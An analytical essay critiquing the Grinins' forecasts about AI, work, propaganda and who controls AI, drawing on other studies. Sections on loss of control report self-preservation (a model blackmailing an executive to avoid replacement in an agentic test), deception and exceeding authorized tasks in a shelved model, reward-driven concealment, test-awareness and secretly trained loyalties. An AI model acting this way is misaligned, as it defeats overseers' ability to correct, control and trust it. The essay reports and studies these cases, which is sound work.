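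The Grinins ask a question about augmented work that is more useful than the numbers: will AI be the specialist's assistant, or will the specialist become a supplement to AI, as Marx and Engels described the factory worker as an appendage of the machine? The Grinins leave this open. Much depends on who sets the pace of work and who can overrule whom. A doctor who consults an AI and rejects its advice is using an assistant, while a clerk who must approve 300 AI decisions a day, with no time to read them, is closer to an appendage. The software may be the same in both cases, so the outcome depends largely on employers.

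In *Sociopolitical Transformations* (2023), Anton Grinin, Leonid Grinin and Sergey Malkov expect the future "cybernetic society" to develop somewhere between two extremes. One extreme, "new feudalism", would be a totalitarian system with modern technology. In the other, the "World-Organism", which they prefer, people would have highly specialized professions but face no discrimination, and would govern themselves through networks and direct democracy.

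In a note to the chapter, Grinin et al. use a model of Malkov's to explain how the worse outcome could arise. In the model, when an economy no longer grows in a way that benefits everyone and becomes a zero-sum game, competition ends in monopoly. The monopolist then distributes goods instead of the market, so the outcome depends on who the monopolist is and which principles they follow. The model doesn't fit the Grinins' other forecasts very well, because the savings they expect from self-regulating systems should leave more to share. The more likely danger seems to be that a few owners take most of the gains in a growing economy.

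The American sociologist Jack Goldstone, who has edited books with Leonid Grinin, makes this point more directly than the Grinins do. In *Review of 'Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging'*, Goldstone (2025) asks how societies can prevent a future in which a few investors and executives profit from labour-saving technology while former workers have less and less. He observes that markets have tended to concentrate such gains, and suggests that societies may need new social contracts. He is hopeful that machines could do much of today's work, freeing people to look after the old. But somebody would have to pay the carers, so this too depends on how societies distribute the gains.

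### Losing the habit of checking

The Grinins also fear that if chatbots become convenient advisers, people may stop double-checking facts and just accept the answers. Their work would then become shallower and less reliable, and they would draw less on their own experience and make serious mistakes for which they could blame only themselves. Grinin and colleagues think this process began long ago, citing Wikipedia as an example, and that AI will probably speed it up. They also expect people's style to follow the chatbot's, so that AI begins to shape how people think and write, and its owners can insert whatever they like.

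There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether the trust or the lack of effort came first.

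Shen and Tamkin (2026) avoid that problem by running an experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. They randomly assigned the developers to work with or without an AI assistant, then tested how well they understood the library. Developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But developers who asked the AI to explain things scored much better than those who just let it write the code.

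The experiment shows that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it, even when they save hardly any time. It is small and covers one short session, so it can't show that AI makes people worse at skills they already have. The finding still supports the Grinins' worry about dependence. It also makes the shortage of junior jobs more serious, because the beginners who do find work may also learn more slowly.

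### From voluntary to compulsory

In the first part of their article, Grinin and colleagues argue that people can also become dependent on a technology because they have no practical way to refuse it. Their example is devices that monitor health. Watches and wristbands already record pulse, movement and sleep. Developers are working on wearable devices that detect strong emotion and vibrate or squeeze the wrist as a signal to calm down, and on software that recognizes burnout from heart rhythm. The Grinins see benefits in this monitoring as long as it is voluntary and nobody else gets the data.

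The Grinins doubt that health monitoring will stay voluntary. Nobody had to buy a mobile phone at first, but people without one now cannot open a bank account or log in to many services, and may be worse off than if they had no identity card. No law has to require the device, because once nearly everyone has one, banks and public offices design their services around it and let the alternatives disappear. The Grinins expect health monitoring to grow over a few decades into a "techno-medical-biological environment" that watches people's condition constantly, and they want it to restrict rights and freedoms as little as possible.

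The mechanism is real but not automatic. Banks need to confirm who their customers are, and phones let them do so. A wristband becomes hard to refuse only if an insurer or employer attaches money to it. That nearly happened in West Virginia in 2018, when the insurance scheme for state employees planned to charge people an extra $25 a month for not joining a fitness-tracking programme. Teachers objected, and the scheme dropped the plan around the time of their statewide strike. Public refusal, which Komlosy found missing from the Grinins' theory, can therefore stop this process if it comes early enough.

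AI at work may be a better example than wristbands. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and teams had to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more staff. A programmer who would rather write code by hand to keep the skill may no longer have that choice.

### The remedy in education

The Grinins' answer is mainly educational. They want schools and universities to teach students of every subject the necessary technical skills, as firmly as they teach reading, writing and arithmetic, so that a humanities student can work comfortably with AI. They also want to protect independent and creative people from being pushed aside by inforgs and those who control AI, and they call for limits on the development of LLMs and on the material developers use to train them.

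The Grinins want AI to assist teachers rather than replace them. Terry Sejnowski expected education to rely on AI teachers within about ten years, which the Grinins think is far too soon. They make an exception for narrow subjects that people are willing to study alone, such as foreign languages, and they consider distance learning a greater threat to quality at present. Early results suggest that their exception is too narrow. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than in a well-taught class. However, teachers had designed the tutor and instructed it not to give away whole solutions.

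That detail matters for the Grinins' remedy because technical training and independent thinking can work against each other. A student who learns to get good essays out of a chatbot has gained a technical skill but may have learned nothing about the subject. Schools could have students do some work without AI first, then teach them to question its answers and ask it for explanations. But a child who starts school in 2026 won't look for a first job until the late 2030s at the earliest. Education can do little for young programmers who are already struggling to find work, and it won't change who owns the AI systems.

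## Who controls AI, and whether AI could escape control

For the Grinins, the most important question about AI is who owns it. Grinin and colleagues end the September 2024 part of their article with what they call a simple idea that has been lost in the hysteria. It amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. No non-human intelligence is, or ever will be, "an independent actor". AI will always be a tool that humans create and control.
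2. The people who manage a technology control it.
3. The elites who manage AI answer to no one.

They conclude that society needs to control the "customers" of AI rather than the technology. These customers are the governments, companies and financiers who commission AI, not the public who use it. The first two premises make up the tool thesis, the claim that AI is and will remain an instrument under human control.

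In *Борьба за новый мировой порядок* ("The Struggle for a New World Order", 2025), written without his usual co-authors, Anton Grinin applies the same idea to states, writing that whoever owns technology owns the world. He expects technological change to speed up further and to bring dangers in both AI and weapons.

The third premise is exaggerated, because authorities sometimes restrain AI companies. Italy's data protection regulator, for example, kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month in 2023. But weak oversight is enough for the argument, and oversight is often weak because outsiders rarely know what a company has trained its model to do.

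### Propaganda, elections and thought decoding

The Grinins expect chatbots to become powerful tools of propaganda and censorship. An owner can fill a chatbot's training data with biased texts, and the more there are, the stronger the effect. Rival ideological chatbots may come into conflict, as websites do now. Burovsky (2026) reviews Anton Grinin's book sympathetically in *World Order and Its Future* and quotes a description of AI and interfaces as "information and ideological weapons of colossal power".

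Something like this has already happened, though clumsily. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. Users noticed at once because the answers were absurd, but they might never notice a subtler change.

Grinin and colleagues also describe how LLMs could help manipulate voters. A campaign would use them to analyse what a social group writes, model how its members think, and track changes in the group to influence it. Experiments support the general worry more than this particular method. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The conversations shifted political opinions, but tailoring the arguments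 to the individual added little. Extra training in persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the more persuasive models tended to make more false statements. Whoever controls the training therefore seems to have the greatest advantage, which fits the Grinins' concern with owners better than their own example does.

The Grinins' most alarming example is a "decoder" of thoughts. A volunteer lies in a brain scanner for up to 15 hours listening to podcasts, while a model learns to match patterns of brain activity with the words. The model can then produce text that roughly matches the meaning of what the person hears or imagines. The Grinins think such research could lead to punishment for "thought crime" and want it stopped.

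In 2023 the University of Texas researchers who built the decoder found that it didn't work on people it hadn't been trained on. Volunteers could also defeat it by counting or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 two of the researchers cut the training needed for a new person to about an hour, so the first protection is weakening. But the method still needs a scanner the size of a small room and a person who lies still and cooperates. A complete ban would also harm the patients the decoder could help most, such as people who have lost their speech after a stroke.

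The Grinins also misread the study *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) as a step towards reading minds. Hu and Clune trained an AI agent to put its plans into words as it acted, partly so that people could control it by stopping it before it did something dangerous.

### The exchange with Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines. In a 2023 interview, he said he had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything remotely like human intelligence. Then computers began doing things he had thought they shouldn't be able to do. He now felt the whole human race was about to be eclipsed, and he thought about it every day.

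Grinin and colleagues quote him at length under the heading "AI will subjugate humans" and reply that this "looks like technological hysteria". They argue that technologies do not enslave anyone, and that at worst people have to change their skills and way of life. They add that dangerous technologies tend to provoke countermeasures, as when the threat of retaliation made nuclear war less likely. They also say that talk of enslavement by machines distracts people from the groups that could use AI to gain excessive power.

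But in the passages the Grinins quote, Hofstadter doesn't predict that AI will enslave people. He fears that it will become far more intelligent than they are and that they will no longer understand it, which could happen even if everyone stayed free. The Grinins' reply doesn't address that fear. Unlike his distress, Hofstadter's change of mind is some evidence about AI, because he had long been a sceptic and admitted that his forecast had failed. The Grinins also use strong language, calling GPT-3 "truly terrifying" and writing that the main thing is for AI not to become a Frankenstein's monster.

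### A bank and a shelved model

Grinin and colleagues give lending as one example of decisions left to algorithms. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman with a steady income because many people in her district default. No employee has looked at her application, so in one sense the program made the decision. But the bank chose the data and the level of risk it would accept, and it can change the program or turn it off. The tool thesis fits this case very well. The Grinins argue that "giving" AI the right to decide really means that powerful people usurp the right to impose their own goals. In this case, their argument is a useful warning against letting a bank blame its software. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

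GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release that October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

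OpenAI owned the model and had strong commercial reasons to make it act as intended, but had failed to do so. The company could still decide whether to release it, which supports the Grinins. "Control" can mean either of these abilities, and the second premise is convincing only if readers don't distinguish between them. The Grinins also write that "any technology is controlled by those who control it", which is true by definition and so doesn't help settle the question.

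They add that managers control a technology "at least in its primary intended use", and that nobody calculates its other effects. Deception was not an intended use of GPT-6.1 Astra, so they concede most of what a critic of the tool thesis needs.

The first premise has a similar problem, because the Grinins don't define "independent actor". If they mean a being with its own interests, the premise may be true, but people can also lose control of something that has no interests, such as a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The Grinins compare AI with biological technologies and add "remember Covid-19", but a pathogen is a poor example of a danger that stays under its owner's control.

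### The case for loss of control

In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Grinins profile Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as "godfathers of artificial intelligence", but don't mention that both had publicly warned about this danger in 2023.

The argument for taking loss of control seriously starts with how developers make modern AI. They train a model rather than writing its rules line by line, so they can't look up what it will aim for. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and hiding a mistake may score as well as avoiding it. A system with almost any long-term goal will also do better if it keeps running and keeps its access to computers and money, so it can have a reason to resist correction even without any desire for power. If it can recognize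 when people are testing it, good test results no longer show that it is safe. Competition also pushes companies to give their systems more access and less supervision.

Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2025 that existing AI systems were not capable enough to escape control, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. AI systems have become much more capable since then. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats the problem as one of "indications and warning", a term intelligence services use for signs of a coming attack.

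In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. In one test, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told it to protect itself. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it does show that a model can act against the people who manage it, and in ways that nobody wants. Rescorla (2026) argues more broadly, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them.

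### Alignment as upbringing

The Grinins' best reply concerns safety rules. They accept that alignment has fundamental limits, citing a 2023 study in which Wolf and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model. Wolf's team proved that if training makes an unwanted behaviour less likely but doesn't remove it, some prompt will still bring it out. Grinin and colleagues answer that other machines also fail, sometimes badly, but that rules of operation make disasters "rare and largely tolerable". They expect the same of AI once such rules exist everywhere.

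Aviation is strong evidence for this reply. No engineer has built an aircraft that cannot crash, yet flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago, because investigators study each crash and regulators change the rules. Much AI safety work follows the same pattern, and OpenAI's tests did catch GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. But the method works only if society survives each accident and learns from it, and if the system behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. The Grinins themselves write that the most serious danger of AI is that people will notice the threats only when it is too difficult to change anything, in which case learning from accidents won't be enough.

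Their description of alignment is also hard to reconcile with the tool thesis. They compare alignment to parenting, and in a note to the 2023 Russian version they favour translating the term as "upbringing". The comparison is apt in some ways, since developers reinforce behaviour they want and discourage behaviour they don't. But children, unlike tools, need an upbringing, and they grow up to be independent actors, as good parents intend.

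This tension also appears in the first part of the article, where Grinin and colleagues list AI's abilities. They write that AI has goals, makes plans, can work with unclear instructions and is capable of "self-organization and self-development". They conclude that it "is really capable of making decisions". In his 2025 book, Anton Grinin adds that self-managing systems may change their own programs as their tasks or surroundings change. He expects such systems to become about ten times more autonomous in the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution. People could still control these systems, but only by constantly testing and monitoring them. The Grinins, however, mostly assume that whoever owns a system controls it.

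### Two nearer positions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades. But they explain how control could work without perfect alignment. An organization can restrict what a system can access, monitor and audit it, and install automatic shut-offs, much as engineers build safe machines from unreliable parts. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

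This argument supplies much of what is missing from the Grinins' version. It depends on companies adopting AI cautiously where mistakes are costly, and on supervisors keeping up with the AI. Both are harder now that agents complete long tasks alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the Grinins about early restrictions, arguing that limiting who can develop powerful AI would concentrate it in fewer hands and make society less resilient.

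The Grinins' fear of powerful owners is closer to the concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, that protection would disappear. The three researchers are especially worried about AI loyal to the head of a company or government, loyalties secretly trained into a model, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

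In this scenario the danger is AI that obeys too well, so solving alignment would not remove it. A secret loyalty would also be a problem for the Grinins' second premise, because a system might serve people other than its official managers. Davidson and colleagues make a stronger case than the Grinins do, since they describe specific routes to power that an auditor could look for and don't need to assume that a conspiracy already exists.

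### The trouble with "globalists"

The Grinins often assume something close to that. They call the people they fear "globalists". *О попытках совершить глобалистскую революцию* ("On Attempts to Carry Out a Globalist Revolution"; Grinin and Grinin, 2022) defines them as a powerful alliance of leading figures in finance, business and the highest elite whose plans go against the interests of their own states. The definition gives no way to tell who belongs to the alliance. By 2024 the Grinins were also warning of a "symbiosis" between governments and the biggest global players, so in their account states can be the globalists' victims or their partners.

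The Grinins also use the alliance to explain too much. In the 2022 chapter, they attribute climate policy, changes related to COVID-19, conflict within American society and shifts in US foreign policy to a surge of globalist activity. Each has simpler explanations, and an obvious one for climate policy is that the planet is warming. In a footnote to his 2025 book, Anton Grinin writes that some of the forecasters he has just cited lead or serve the globalists and are working to seize power in the world, but he doesn't say which ones.

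To test the theory, the Grinins would have to name the members and predict something they would do together that separate, competing companies would not. Public evidence suggests that AI companies do compete. Their leaders poach each other's staff and sue each other, as Musk has sued OpenAI. The word "globalist" especially needs a precise definition because it is also common in conspiracy theories, some of them antisemitic. The concern about concentrated power is stronger without the theory.

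A note in the 2024 article has a similar weakness. Grinin and colleagues write, without citing a source, that people will be learning about new and more serious side effects of COVID-19 vaccination for many years. The best-known serious side effects, heart inflammation and unusual blood clots, are rare, and health authorities identified them within months of the start of mass vaccination.

### Remedies

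The Grinins want strict limits on AI now, because loosening them later will be easier than imposing them on a technology that has already spread. This is sensible when the possible harm is irreversible. But loosening rules can be hard too. The EU's strict rules on genetically modified crops date from 2001 and stayed largely unchanged for two decades. Delay also does harm, especially in medicine, the field the Grinins' own theory depends on.

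To show the danger of haste, they claim that the atomic bombings of 1945 happened because a war was going on and no one yet suspected the consequences. If the bombs had been ready three or four months later, they write, nobody would have dropped them. But in June 1945, James Franck and other scientists on the bomb project warned the US government that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and the government went ahead anyway. The example is better evidence for their third premise, that people in power can ignore those who know the risks.

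A greater obstacle is competition between states. Anton Grinin says the most important strategy, and the path to success, is to introduce new technology in time and get ahead of rivals. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits unless its rivals do too, and the Grinins don't explain how to make that happen.

Grinin and colleagues welcomed the EU's AI Act as an important step but dismissed UNESCO's 2021 recommendations as a declaration that no one intends to follow. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

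| What the Grinins want | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Early limits on AI development | Bans some uses, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring, but sets no ceiling on a model's abilities |
| Transparent algorithms | Requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them |
| An end to monopolies | Leaves this to competition law |
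| Rules on training data | Requires a public summary of the data and a policy for complying with copyright law |
| Control over states and secret services | Exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that helps them comply lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Regulators can therefore watch both the technology and its owners, as European regulators do.

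Transparency would help most against propaganda. After the Grok incident, xAI published the instructions it gives the chatbot, so outsiders can look for political bias in them. Independent testing is more useful than publishing the whole model. Publication would reveal less than the Grinins seem to expect, because nobody can simply read the billions of numbers that the model's behaviour depends on.

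Breaking up monopolies would make it harder for one owner to shape what everyone reads, but it could also create more competitors who feel they have no time for safety tests. It also wouldn't remove the main cause of concentration. The Grinins note that chip factories get exponentially more expensive as chips become more complex, and they blame this for the "monstrous monopolization" of chip production. Rules on training data could even strengthen the largest companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, a sum that few smaller developers could afford.

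Grinin and colleagues admit that they don't know how to limit generative AI without making the limits a tool for strengthening the government. Their example is a planned Chinese law against using AI if more than 5% of its training data is "illegal and harmful", which includes anything China's internet censors block. (The 5% limit comes from a technical standard rather than a law, and it applies to each source of data.) The EU's AI Act shows a different side of the problem, because its national security exemption largely excludes the intelligence services of the governments that approved it.

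Dividing the power to oversee AI may be part of the answer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that several bodies should share access to the most capable systems and that independent experts should check those systems for secret loyalties. Courts and parliaments could apply the same checks to governments. That could work where judges can already overrule ministers, but it offers little protection elsewhere.
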